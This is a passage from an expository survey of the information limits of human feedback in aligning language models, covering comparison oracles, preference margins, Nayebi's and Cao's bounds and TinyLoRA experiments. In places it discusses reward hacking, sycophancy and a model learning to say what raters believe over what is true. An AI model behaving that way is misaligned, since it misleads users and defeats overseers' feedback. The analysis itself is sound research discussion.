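The logarithms and constants add substantially to the number of comparisons. Wu and colleagues' method needs up to 200 billion exact scores on the billion-dimensional problem. Richtárik and Mahran's method needs about 18 trillion comparisons on the same problem, 36 per dimension in each of 500 steps.

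Zhang and Li had asked whether comparisons could achieve the speed of accelerated gradient methods, which need only order √(LR²/e) gradients (a gradient is the vector of slopes in all d directions). Those methods use the gradient's length to decide how far to move. Comparisons can reveal the gradient's direction but not its length, because multiplying f by 10 makes every gradient 10 times longer without changing the answer to any comparison.

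Richtárik and Mahran's method works without the length. Each step has three parts:

1. **Find the direction.** Comparing the current point with one a tiny distance away along each axis gives the sign of the slope on that axis. A tournament of d − 1 further comparisons finds an axis on which the slope is nearly the steepest. For every other axis, the method then finds the ratio of its slope to the steepest one by bisection. To test whether the ratio is above b, it takes a tiny step along the axis and a step b times as long backward along the steepest one, and checks whether the value rises. These ratios and signs determine the direction of the gradient. This part follows a procedure by Zhang and Li.
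2. **Search along a line.** The method uses comparisons to find the lowest point in the downhill direction, so it does not have to calculate how far to go.
3. **Search a plane.** The method keeps a running total of the gradient directions it has found, each as an arrow of length 1. It then finds the lowest point in the plane that passes through the original starting point, the point from the line search, and the end of the running total (drawn from the starting point).

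The plane search makes the method fast. At the lowest point of a plane, the gradient is perpendicular to the plane, so each new gradient direction is at a right angle to the sum of the earlier ones. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of K unit directions has length √K, whereas it would have length K if they all pointed the same way. Every direction is partly aligned with the line from the minimum to the starting point, and the alignment is stronger when the remaining error is large compared with the slope. If the error stayed large, the sum would be longer than √K unless the slopes were steep, but steep slopes let the line search reduce the error quickly. With exact searches, the error after K steps is therefore at most 2LR²/K².

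Human raters could not provide comparisons this precise. Even when LR²/e is only 100, the plane search has to find the lowest value to within about 5 × 10⁻²³ of LR². If every answer is right with some fixed probability above 1/2, the method can repeat each comparison and take a majority vote. Richtárik and Mahran leave open the case in which reliability falls toward 1/2 as options get closer in value, as in the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models.

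Noisy answers can help by revealing the size of the gap in reward between two options. A perfect rater always prefers the better option, however small the gap, but under the Bradley-Terry model a rater picks the better option more often as the gap grows. Chayti and colleagues estimate the gap by repeating a comparison until the answer changes. If the same answer came up k times in a row before the change, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k reward units in favor of the option chosen those k times. A single estimate is very noisy, but its expected value is exactly the true gap. An estimate takes three comparisons on average when the options are equally good, and about 20 when people prefer one of them 95% of the time.

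The method requires a known reliability curve and independent answers to repeated questions, and may not be worth the extra effort. When Chayti and colleagues fit a small neural network to medical data using simulated comparisons, a simpler method that used only the winner of each comparison reached a slightly lower final loss, 0.493 against 0.503.

### Preference margins in real data

How often people face close choices is an empirical question. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured preference margins, where the margin is the share of people who prefer the better option minus 1/2. Detecting a margin of m takes about

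n = 2.63/m²

judgments, for a 90% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments. This is the same rule as in the theorem for κ = 2, and it has the same cause, since the information in an answer shrinks with the square of the edge.

Lee's main data come from Chatbot Arena, a public platform where users write their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. For the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments, the median margin was 0.321, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. Six pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median was 0.072, which takes 506 judgments. Lee found close comparisons in three other datasets too:

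| Dataset | What people compared | Comparisons with a margin of 0.10 or less | Median margin among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Chat answers to users' own prompts | 6 of 34 (18%) | 0.072 |
| MT-Bench | Chat answers to a fixed set of prompts | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.037 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Generated images | 710 of 5,016 (14%) | 0.045 |
| BigCodeArena | Code and the results of running it | 27 of 66 (41%) | 0.049 |

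Detecting the difference in the median close comparison takes 1,878 judgments on MT-Bench and over a thousand in the image and code datasets. These estimates are rough because the Arena and MT-Bench figures rest on few pairs of models, and the other two datasets include comparisons with as few as ten judgments. With ten judgments, chance alone typically shifts the measured margin by about 0.16.

The required numbers are also too low, because Lee dropped ties. In the median Arena pair, 11% of votes were ties, and among close pairs 21% were. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side raised the number of judgments needed from 186 to 300 for an Arena pair at the tenth percentile of margins.

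All these margins come from comparing different models or their outputs, which can differ a great deal. An optimizer improving a single model has to compare versions that are much more alike. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.072 corresponds to a gap of 0.29 reward units. With an improvement of 0.01 units, people would choose the better version 50.25% of the time, and detecting the improvement would take about 420,000 judgments by Lee's formula. Meta used 1.4 million comparisons to train a reward model for Llama 2. If Meta had used them to test new versions of the model instead, they would have been enough to confirm three such improvements.

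## The view that human judgment is too narrow a channel

The bounds so far concern a search for good weights. Some researchers argue that people cannot supply enough judgments even to tell a model what they want, whatever its weights are. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the most general version of this argument. It considers perfectly rational, cooperative agents with unlimited computing power. If even these agents would have to exchange an impractical amount of information to agree on everything people value, then tired raters and imperfect models will need at least as much.

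### What raters can supply

Developers of the later models in Chalkidis's survey published no label counts, so outsiders have to guess how many labels developers now use. A company with 1,000 raters who each made 20 judgments an hour, 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would collect 40 million judgments a year, about 29 times as many as Meta used for Llama 2. At one bit each, those judgments would fit in five megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. If the raters were right 73% of the time, each judgment would carry 0.16 bits, and the total would fall from 40 million bits to 6.4 million.

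Searching for a billion weights directly can require 312.5 million answers, which this workforce would need almost eight years to provide even if every answer were an exact score. But nobody has to find the weights that way, so it is fairer to compare what the workforce can provide with the amount of information needed to describe what people want.

### Nayebi's agreement model

Nayebi treats alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of a task, such as a prompt together with everything the model has done so far, a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different knowledge and priors, exchange messages and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They count as agreeing when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected values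 differ by at most e with probability above 1 − δ.

The main theorem is that some objectives and priors require at least order

M·N²·log(1/e)

bits of messages. The agents are honest, their messages arrive without noise and computation is free, so better algorithms or more careful raters would not help. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, Nayebi applies the argument to brain-computer interfaces as well. A faster link to the brain would not reduce the number of bits that have to cross it.

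A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a person's ideal setting for one objective is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a model has to guess it to within 0.01 with 95% probability. As in the counting bound, t bits from the person let the model choose among at most 2^t guesses. Each guess covers at most 2% of the range, so 2^t × 0.02 has to be at least 0.95, which takes six bits. Five unrelated objectives take 30 bits if the person sends them one at a time, and a million take six million. Making the tolerance ten times finer adds three bits per objective.

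If each objective takes six bits, the 1,000 raters could settle more than six million unrelated objectives a year, or about a million if they are right 73% of the time. That is far more than a company would write down in a list of principles. The theorem makes alignment infeasible only if M is astronomically large.

Nayebi's example of such a case is one objective for every state. If a prompt is 100 word pieces long and drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible prompts, and no workforce could judge them all. But the proof treats the objectives as unrelated, so the right answer to one prompt would give no information about the right answer to another that differed only by a comma. The main question is how many independent facts it takes to describe what people want, and the theorem takes that number as an input rather than estimating it.

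The factor N² is also doubtful. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves the bound with an objective proportional to the sum of N private numbers, one per agent. The proof finds the minimum number of bits for a pair of agents and multiplies it by the number of pairs. With 1,000 agents, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% reliability, this gives about 2.8 million bits.

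But one message can serve many pairs of agents. If each agent announces its own number to everyone in six bits, all 1,000 agents agree to within 0.01 after 6,000 bits. If messages have to go through a coordinator who collects the numbers and sends back the total, about 22,000 bits are enough. So this proof supports growth in proportion to N, not N². Nayebi's summary also gives a factor of N, but on the grounds that AI systems mostly need to agree with people and not with one another.

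### Large state spaces and rare failures

Nayebi's other bounds depend on D, the number of states. One is of order M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/e)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. If D is 10^470, this bound is impractically large even for a single objective.

The bound applies to a narrower class of conversations, in which the agents align their priors before they settle the objective. Each bit of a message may change the relative odds of any two states by no more than a fixed factor. Nayebi defends this rule by arguing that agents usually update their beliefs in small steps. Under the rule, no message can rule out a state completely, although people do this whenever they say "not that one." An agent that knew the state could name it in log₂ D bits, about 1,561 for the 100-piece prompt, but the rule forbids such a message. The factor D therefore comes from requiring gradual persuasion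 and does not apply to every way of communicating.

Nayebi studies how agents with limited computing power learn from random samples. If two agents' priors differ only by a small amount ν, they may need at least on the order of 1/ν samples to find the difference. Human feedback has a similar problem. Suppose a model does something terrible on one prompt in ten billion. Then 40 million judgments of random outputs have a 0.4% chance of including one case, while a service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce one about every ten days.

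Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high measured reward by doing something people do not want, is inevitable in large state spaces. The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that random sampling misses rare states. A model may still behave well in a state where nobody has tested it, and people can search for dangerous cases instead of relying on random sampling to find them.

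Nayebi also gives an example in which two agents with limited computing power discuss one objective. They share a prior and need only agree to within one half, but the estimated number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. This number is an upper limit on the time one procedure could take while imitating ideal reasoners, so it does not show that agreement has to be slow.

Nayebi does not think alignment is impossible, and in a June 2026 talk advised choosing small sets of objectives and concentrating on the most important parts of the state space. The summary proposes five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, doing the task. Having only five objectives keeps M small, but most of the remaining difficulty lies in getting the model to apply them correctly across a very large number of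 situations.

### Feedback as a channel of limited capacity

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) argues that if human judgment passes on too little information, collecting more labels is not enough. In Cao's model, a person first turns what they want into an internal judgment and then expresses that judgment as a label. Each stage can pass on only a limited amount of information, and the smaller of the two limits is the capacity C.

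Suppose there are K equally likely targets, each with one right response, and any other response counts as an error. Cao's theorem then says that the error rate is at least

1 − (C + 1)/log₂ K,

with C in bits. For 1,024 targets and a capacity of one bit, at least 80% of responses are wrong. Getting the error rate down to 10% takes a capacity of at least eight bits. The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels cannot push the error below this floor while everything else stays the same.

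The conclusion follows from Cao's setup, which draws a new target for every label, independently of the earlier ones. The task is like guessing a stranger's secret number between 1 and 1,024 after one yes/no answer, then starting again with another stranger. Practice with earlier strangers doesn't help. In the theorem, the context doesn't help either, because it contains no clue about which target is right.

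If all the labels concern the same target, m labels can carry up to m·C bits about it. With C replaced by m·C in the formula, the floor falls with each label and reaches zero after nine. By the counting bound, ten well-chosen, noiseless answers are enough to identify the target.

Both situations occur in practice. A company's policy on medical advice is a single target, and thousands of labels can help specify it. What one user means by one ambiguous request is closer to Cao's case, although the request itself usually gives some clue. The theorem is a reason to ask that user a better question, but it doesn't show that a large number of labels can't specify a fixed policy.

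Cao also divides what a model learns from its labels into information about the true targets and information about the labels' own noise and bias. The capacity of the labels limits how much the model can learn about the targets. Once it has learned that much, more training can only fit the noise and bias. Cao suggests this as a cause of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but offers it as an interpretation and does not test it. The division does not require a new target for every label, so it could also apply to a fixed policy.

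### When raters err in the same direction

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate the effect of such bias. Two possible reward functions disagree about the best response on a fraction α of prompts, the hard ones. On these prompts, raters choose the better response with probability 1/2 + b if one reward function is correct and 1/2 − b if the other is. On all other prompts, they choose either response with equal probability. The learner receives n comparisons on randomly drawn prompts and has to work out which reward function is correct.

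If γ is the average loss from choosing the wrong one, Gaikwad proves that no learner can guarantee an expected loss below

(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ),

where κ = 4b·atanh(2b), or about 8b² when b is small. The paper's subtitle is *Why the Gap Always Wins*, but this lower bound shrinks exponentially as judgments accumulate. If 1% of prompts are hard and b is 0.05, about 16,000 judgments bring it down to 1% of γ.

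Gaikwad also considers a detector that recognizes the hard prompts. In the same example, the learner would screen about 92,000 prompts and ask people about only the 921 or so that the detector flags. A simple majority vote among those answers would reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ. Either way, the number of human judgments is small compared with the 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

The vote works only if the labels differ under the two reward functions. Under Gaikwad's definitions, they do not differ when there are only two responses, A and B. If A is better, 55% of raters choose the better response, A. If B is better, only 45% choose the better response, so 55% still choose A. Because the labels are the same in both cases, the learner cannot tell which reward function is correct from any number of them, even with the detector. The lower bound still holds but is much too low, because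 the learner can never guarantee a loss below γ/2.

This failure supports the narrow-channel view better than the theorem does. When raters make independent mistakes, a company can average them out by paying for more judgments. But if raters reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more judgments will repeat the same error. Correcting it requires a different kind of evidence, such as an assessment from an expert who has time to check the answer.

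### Whether pretraining leaves only a pointer

The main objection to Nayebi's argument came from a commenter on the summary. If human values are large, complex and fragile, but a model could work out almost all of them from its pretraining data, people would have to supply only a pointer, a short piece of information that specifies which of the things it has learned the model should use.

Nayebi replied that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses. A short pointer works only if pretraining has already resolved most of the ambiguity, so the lower bound applies "regardless of where the bits are paid." The commenter accepted this but answered that 30 trillion tokens (the word pieces that make up training text) come to about 10^15 bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

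Nayebi is right about the total information needed to identify what people want, but pretraining text can supply part of it. Suppose there are 2^20 equally likely candidates for what people want, and the text rules out all but 1,024. Identifying the right one takes 20 bits. The text supplies ten, and raters must supply the other ten. A bound on all 20 bits is correct if reading the text counts as communication, but then it does not limit the number of human judgments.

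The theorem's proof assumes that the agents start out knowing nothing about one another's private numbers. That assumption fits poorly with a model that has read trillions of words by people. In the small case with a tolerance of 0.01, if the model has learned from text that a person's ideal setting lies within a range 0.1 wide, it needs three bits from the person instead of six. If it can already predict the setting to within 0.01, it needs none.

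The commenter's estimate of the size of the text is reasonable. With a vocabulary of 100,000, 30 trillion tokens come to about 5 × 10^14 bits before any compression. Most of those bits have nothing to do with values, but even one useful bit per million tokens would add up to 30 million bits, about as many as the 1,000 raters could provide in nine months if they made no mistakes.

The commenter only supposed that pretraining data contain nearly everything a model needs to know about human values, and the size of the data does not prove it. Still, human judgments could supply even a fairly long pointer. If the base model gave the right candidate a probability of only one in 2^1,000, about 1,000 well-chosen, noise-free answers could identify it.

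A pointer can also be short and yet impossible to convey through judgments. If pretraining has left two candidates, "say what is true" and "say what the raters believe," the pointer is one bit long. Both candidates fit every label on questions the raters get right. On questions they get wrong, the labels fit only "say what the raters believe," so collecting more of the same judgments would strengthen the model's tendency toward the wrong candidate. To supply the missing bit, someone would have to find questions that the raters get wrong and label them with answers checked in some other way.

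## The view that pretraining has already done most of the specifying

The number of bits needed to pick out a behavior depends on what the model already knows. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Its relative complexity, given some other data, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it when the program can read those data without their counting toward its length. A novel might take a million bits to write out, even after compression. But if the reader owns a library of a million books that includes the novel, 20 bits are enough to identify it.

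*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that an AI would need between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes of information to treat people passably well. The low figure comes partly from a comparison with zookeepers, who can look after a species after reading roughly twenty long books. The high figure allows for a hundred illustrated textbooks on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine and sociology. At one bit per judgment, the 1,000 raters in the earlier example would need 20 years to supply 10^8 bytes and 200,000 years to supply 10^12.

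But books like these already exist, and the post suggests giving the AI a bibliography in place of most of the text. Picking one book out of 100 million takes 27 bits, so a list of 10,000 books takes 270,000 bits, which the same raters could supply in 14 hours. A commenter on the post argues more generally that specifying human values takes much less information given a snapshot of the internet than from scratch, and that the smaller figure is more relevant for an AI that has learned from such data.

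This arithmetic shows only how much a shared library can shorten a message, since raters who choose between two answers can't send book titles. Nobody has measured the relative complexity of human values, but researchers have measured how small a change can make a pretrained model much better at a task.

### Bits per token and bits per episode

Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward for a complete attempt at a task.

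Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can learn from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model could learn from a token at the start of pretraining. Once it can predict text fairly well, it can learn perhaps 3 bits from each token. A pass-or-fail reward provides one bit if the model succeeds half the time, and less at any other success rate. At 99%, it provides 0.08 bits. DeepSeek's R1 model used between 12,000 and 23,000 tokens on each problem from a difficult math competition, and Ord guesses that long software tasks take about a million. Rewards therefore provide less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts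 the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord suspects the result will be a loss of breadth. Pretraining made models better at thousands of things that no developer chose, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, while reinforcement learning may improve little beyond the tasks in its training set. Ord also cautions that the figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, that partial credit could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are worth very little, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

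Most of the information in text is irrelevant to how well a model does a given task, while all the information in a reward is about success at that task. Suppose a model can solve arithmetic problems but half the time puts its answer where the checker can't find it. The fault is the same across all 10,000 problems in the training set, so one bit of the right kind could fix it for all of them. Written solutions would supply that bit too, but along with thousands of bits about the wording of each solution.

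A few well-chosen bits are enough only if the model is already close to doing the task, and they could never be enough for it to learn English. Programs that learned Atari games from rewards alone needed enormous amounts of play because they had to learn everything from those rewards, including how to make sense of the screen.

Ord's ratio also measures information per unit of computation, but query complexity doesn't count computation. A judgment provides one bit whether the answer is 20 tokens long or 20,000. The longer answer takes more computation to generate and more time for the rater to read, but it doesn't increase the number of judgments needed.

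### A test with three million adjustable numbers

If rewards carry so little information, a small number of weights should be enough to store everything a model learns from them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tests this prediction. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the model's weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix the product BA of two thin matrices, together called an adapter. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns then gets 8,192 adjustable numbers alongside its 16.8 million fixed ones. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million numbers.

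The model trained on about 10,000 math problems and wrote 32 answers to each, which a program marked right or wrong. These roughly 320,000 rewards carry at most one bit each. The adapter has almost ten times as many weights as there were rewards, and earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per weight, so the adapter should have room for about 19 times the information in the rewards.

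As predicted, the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights, both on these problems and on grade-school word problems, when each used the best learning rate found for its size. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model and harder problems, adapters of different sizes and full training had almost identical learning curves. But in supervised training on written answers, where each token carries about one bit, the smaller adapters fell behind once the training data exceeded what they could store.

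Thinking Machines Lab also explains why an episode provides so little information. After each episode, the usual algorithms work out which change in the weights would make that episode's output more likely. They then multiply this change by a number, the advantage, which measures how much better the reward was than expected. The direction of the change depends only on the model and on what it wrote. Since the reward function affects only the advantage, the update satisfies

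information about the reward function ≤ entropy of the advantage.

If the advantage can take B different values, a model learns at most log₂ B bits from each episode, however many weights it has. It can learn much less, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing because all its rewards are the same. This limit applies to algorithms that learn from an episode only through the advantage. Others might learn more, for example by also training the model to predict its environment.

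The experiment's 320,000 bits of feedback are about half the most that the rankings behind InstructGPT could have carried (610,000 bits), so the amount was realistic. The experiment showed that 3 million adjustable parameters are enough to absorb that feedback, but not how few would be enough.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, first factors each weight matrix approximately as UΣVᵀ, keeping only the two directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. The new matrix is

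W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ,

where each P is a small matrix of random numbers that never changes. Training adjusts only the parameters v₁ to v_u. Because different layers can share the same parameters, the total for the whole model can be as low as one.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion weights, and GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems. The model earned a reward for each exactly correct answer. For comparison, Morris and colleagues also trained it to imitate written solutions:

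| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 208 bits at 16 bits each. The random matrices contain no information about the task, and choosing the best of seven learning rates adds less than three bits. Everything the model learned in going from 76% to 91% therefore fits in about 211 bits, the size of about 26 characters of plain text.

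A change in behavior can take a long search to find even when its description is very short. The model went through the problems three times and wrote four solutions to each, so finding those 208 bits took 90,000 pass-or-fail rewards, or more than 400 per bit.

Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as training with rewards. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a written solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to store incidental wording along with the method. With rewards, the model can try many solutions and keep the features that tend to go with correct answers.

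The update needed also shrinks as the model grows. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and averaged the scores over six math tests:

| Model | No training | 13 or 16 parameters | About 200 parameters | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

Training 16 parameters gave the smaller model 29% of the improvement it got from full training, while training 13 gave the larger model 66%. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, whereas in the worst-case bounds every additional weight increases the number of answers needed. They tentatively suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems and has to change only its style, for instance by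 writing longer solutions.

The 208 bits measure the distance from the Instruct version, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Some of the specifying therefore happened between pretraining and the experiment.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In the second set of experiments, the 7B model scores 91.8% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 88.2% without them, a baseline taken from another group's evaluation. Depending on which baseline is right, the 13 parameters add about 15 points or less than 4. If the testing method can change a model's score by 12 points, part of the larger gain may come from presenting answers in the expected form.

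### Other models and other tasks

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant of TinyLoRA on ten models, with 2,098 training runs in all. The ten included base models, which give a better idea of what pretraining alone contributed. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training four parameters with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a 500-problem math test by 6.9 points. The gain was 16.9 points with 256 parameters and 28.5 points with an ordinary adapter of 81 million parameters.

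Training four or fewer parameters had little effect on other model families, changing accuracy by at most 1.9 points on Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Llama and Mistral did have room to improve, since a large adapter raised their GSM8K scores by about 19 points, but the tiny adapters could not produce that gain. Morris and colleagues had also found that Qwen needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama, and noted that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on a model's pretraining data.

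On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Kulkarni and colleagues found gains of at most 1.2 points with up to four parameters, while Morris and colleagues had reported a gain of about 4 points with just one parameter. The experiments differ in how the layers share parameters and how the researchers set the learning rate, so this isn't an exact replication.

Part of the gain on the base Qwen model can be matched without further training by always taking the most probable token. The model solved 43.5% of the 500 problems when it drew each token at random according to its probabilities, and 64.0% when it always took the most probable one. This 20.5-point increase is larger than the gain from training 256 parameters. When the model always took the most probable token, reinforcement learning with four parameters added only 2.2 points.

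With so few parameters, a search can also work from scores alone. Kulkarni and colleagues tried different settings of the adapter, measured the pass rate of each on 256 problems, and used a statistical model to choose the next setting. In effect, they queried a noisy value oracle in a space of one to four dimensions. On average over the larger models, the search exceeded the final accuracy of reinforcement learning after about 2,000 pass-or-fail answers, while reinforcement learning typically used 101,000. The gains were small, at 1.6 to 2.6 points, and the advantage faded with eight or more parameters.

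Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, used TinyLoRA to change how high a simulated robot arm carries objects, which is more like a preference. Adding the word "high" to the robot's instructions had almost no effect. An adapter with 256 parameters raised the carrying height by 120 mm on one training task and 135 mm on the other, and the robot still completed 92% of its attempts.

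However, the robot's success rate on eight tasks outside the training set fell from 96% to 24%. Tcheng and Zhu could undo most such damage by shrinking the update. Another 256-parameter adapter raised the carrying height by 65 mm but left the success rate on those eight tasks at 54%. At 60% strength, it still added 32 mm, and the success rate recovered to 93%. A few hundred parameters were therefore enough to encode the preference, but the reward covered only two tasks and didn't protect the robot's other abilities.

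### What a short update guarantees

A short update can also help prove that a model's improvement will carry over to new prompts. There are only about 2^C possible updates of C bits. If C is small compared with the number of training prompts, it is unlikely that any of these updates would score well on all those prompts by luck.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose there are m training prompts and the model writes n answers to each. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, its average accuracy on new prompts from the same source is at least its training accuracy minus

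(1 + 1/√n)·√((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

The number of weights doesn't appear in C. The base model is fixed in advance, so C counts only the bits needed to get from it to the trained model. C is an upper limit on the complexity of the new behavior relative to the base model.

With 500,000 prompts, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, a 5,000-bit update gives a penalty of 6.6 percentage points. A million-bit update raises the penalty to 94 points, which makes the guarantee useless. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, puts the practical limit at a few kilobytes. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter for the 4-billion-weight model in the experiments is more than 500 times too large.

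To get under this limit, Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter with rewards. They then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate the resulting model token by token, and rounded each of the TinyLoRA adapter's parameters to one of five values. They did this for math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The accuracy they could guarantee was 9% to 51% above the base model's and within 6% to 11% of the compressed model's training accuracy.

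Training the tiny adapter directly on rewards, without a larger model to imitate, lowered the guarantee by 15% on average. The theorem's guarantee depends on the length of the final update but not on how the update was found, so it doesn't show how few rewards a developer could have used. The four training sets ranged from 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts, all with answers a program could check.

The guarantee covers average accuracy on prompts like those in training, so it cannot rule out rare failures. The proof also assumes that the training prompts are independent of the base model, which may not be true if the model was pretrained on public datasets like these.

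### From checkable answers to human preferences

None of these experiments trained a tiny adapter on human comparisons. The math and programming rewards came from programs that checked answers against known solutions or ran tests, and the robot's rewards came from measurements in a simulator. Morris and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend even to science or creative writing.

The view could still hold if raters made random mistakes. The search would need more judgments than it would with a perfect checker, but raters could supply enough information. If they chose correctly 73% of the time, 90,000 judgments would carry about 14,000 bits, almost 70 times the 208 bits in the 13-parameter update. The same 1,000 raters could make those judgments in less than five hours.

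A model that has read enough mathematics can often recognize the right answer to a word problem, but people disagree about how a model should criticize their writing. Suppose 60% want blunt criticism and 40% want gentle criticism. A short update could make the model blunt, make it gentle, or have it ask each user first. A model that has read the internet has seen all these preferences and may predict very well who holds which. Its predictions don't settle whether it should follow the majority or adapt to each person, and raters can't express a view on that if they are asked only which of two critiques they prefer.

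## Whether the unknown is the weights or the reward

The bound of 312.5 million scores for a billion weights applies to an algorithm that can learn how the weights affect quality only by asking for scores. A developer training a language model knows much more. The weights matter to people only through the model's outputs, and a computer can calculate how likely any setting of the weights is to produce a given output, but not how much people will like that output.

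If each of 1,000 prompts has two possible replies, people have to supply only 1,000 numbers, one per prompt, measuring how much better the first reply is than the second. A computer can then compare any two settings of the weights without further human judgments.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers a much larger class of functions. The theorem's hard cases include bowl-shaped functions whose lowest point could lie in any direction in a billion-dimensional space, and 1,000 reward gaps can't produce that many different functions.

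### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses outputs is called a policy. For a single prompt, let π_w(y) be the probability that a policy with weights w writes output y, and let r(y) be the reward people would give that output. The average reward is

f(w) = Σ π_w(y)·r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. To improve the policy, an algorithm needs the slope of f with respect to every weight, written ∇f(w). Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not how much people like a given output, so ∇f(w) = Σ r(y)·∇π_w(y). The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so ∇π_w(y) = π_w(y)·∇log π_w(y), and therefore

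∇f(w) = Σ π_w(y)·r(y)·∇log π_w(y).

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of r(y)·∇log π_w(y) over outputs y sampled from the policy. Human answers enter only through r(y), which is one number per output. The other factor, ∇log π_w(y), has one component per weight, and backpropagation computes all of them, as in pretraining.

In the earlier example, the clear, vague and rude replies have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose their rewards are 1, 0 and −1. If the policy has one adjustable score per reply, and each reply's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, the formula gives slopes of 0.25, 0 and −0.25. Training raises the clear reply's score and lowers the rude reply's. In a large network, the same three rewards would determine the slopes for every weight.

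An algorithm that treats f as a black box needs d + 1 exact scores to measure the slope of f in d dimensions. The policy gradient estimates all d components of the slope from one scored output. The estimate is very noisy, and averaging out the noise can take a huge number of outputs, so asking people to score each one would still take a lot of work. A reward model can score the outputs instead.

The number of weights matters again if people have to compare slightly different models. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, analyzed a method that nudges the weights in random directions and asks people to compare outputs from the original and altered policies. Its error after T steps is at most of order

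Hd/T + d²·√(log M)/√M + H·d^1.5/√N,

where H is the length of a task, N is the number of nudges per step and M is the number of human answers per pair of outputs. If d doubles, keeping the same guarantee takes twice as many steps, eight times as many nudges and about 16 times as many answers per pair, or 256 times as many answers in all. The method may need fewer in practice, since this is only an upper bound. It also has the advantage of working without a reward model or the Bradley-Terry assumption.

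### Learning a reward from comparisons

How many comparisons it takes to learn a reward depends on how complicated the reward is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that it is a weighted sum of k of the pretrained model's features, so the unknowns are k coefficients, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Choosing the coefficients that make people's answers most probable gives, after n comparisons, a typical error of order

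√(k/n)

in the reward gap between two responses that people compared.

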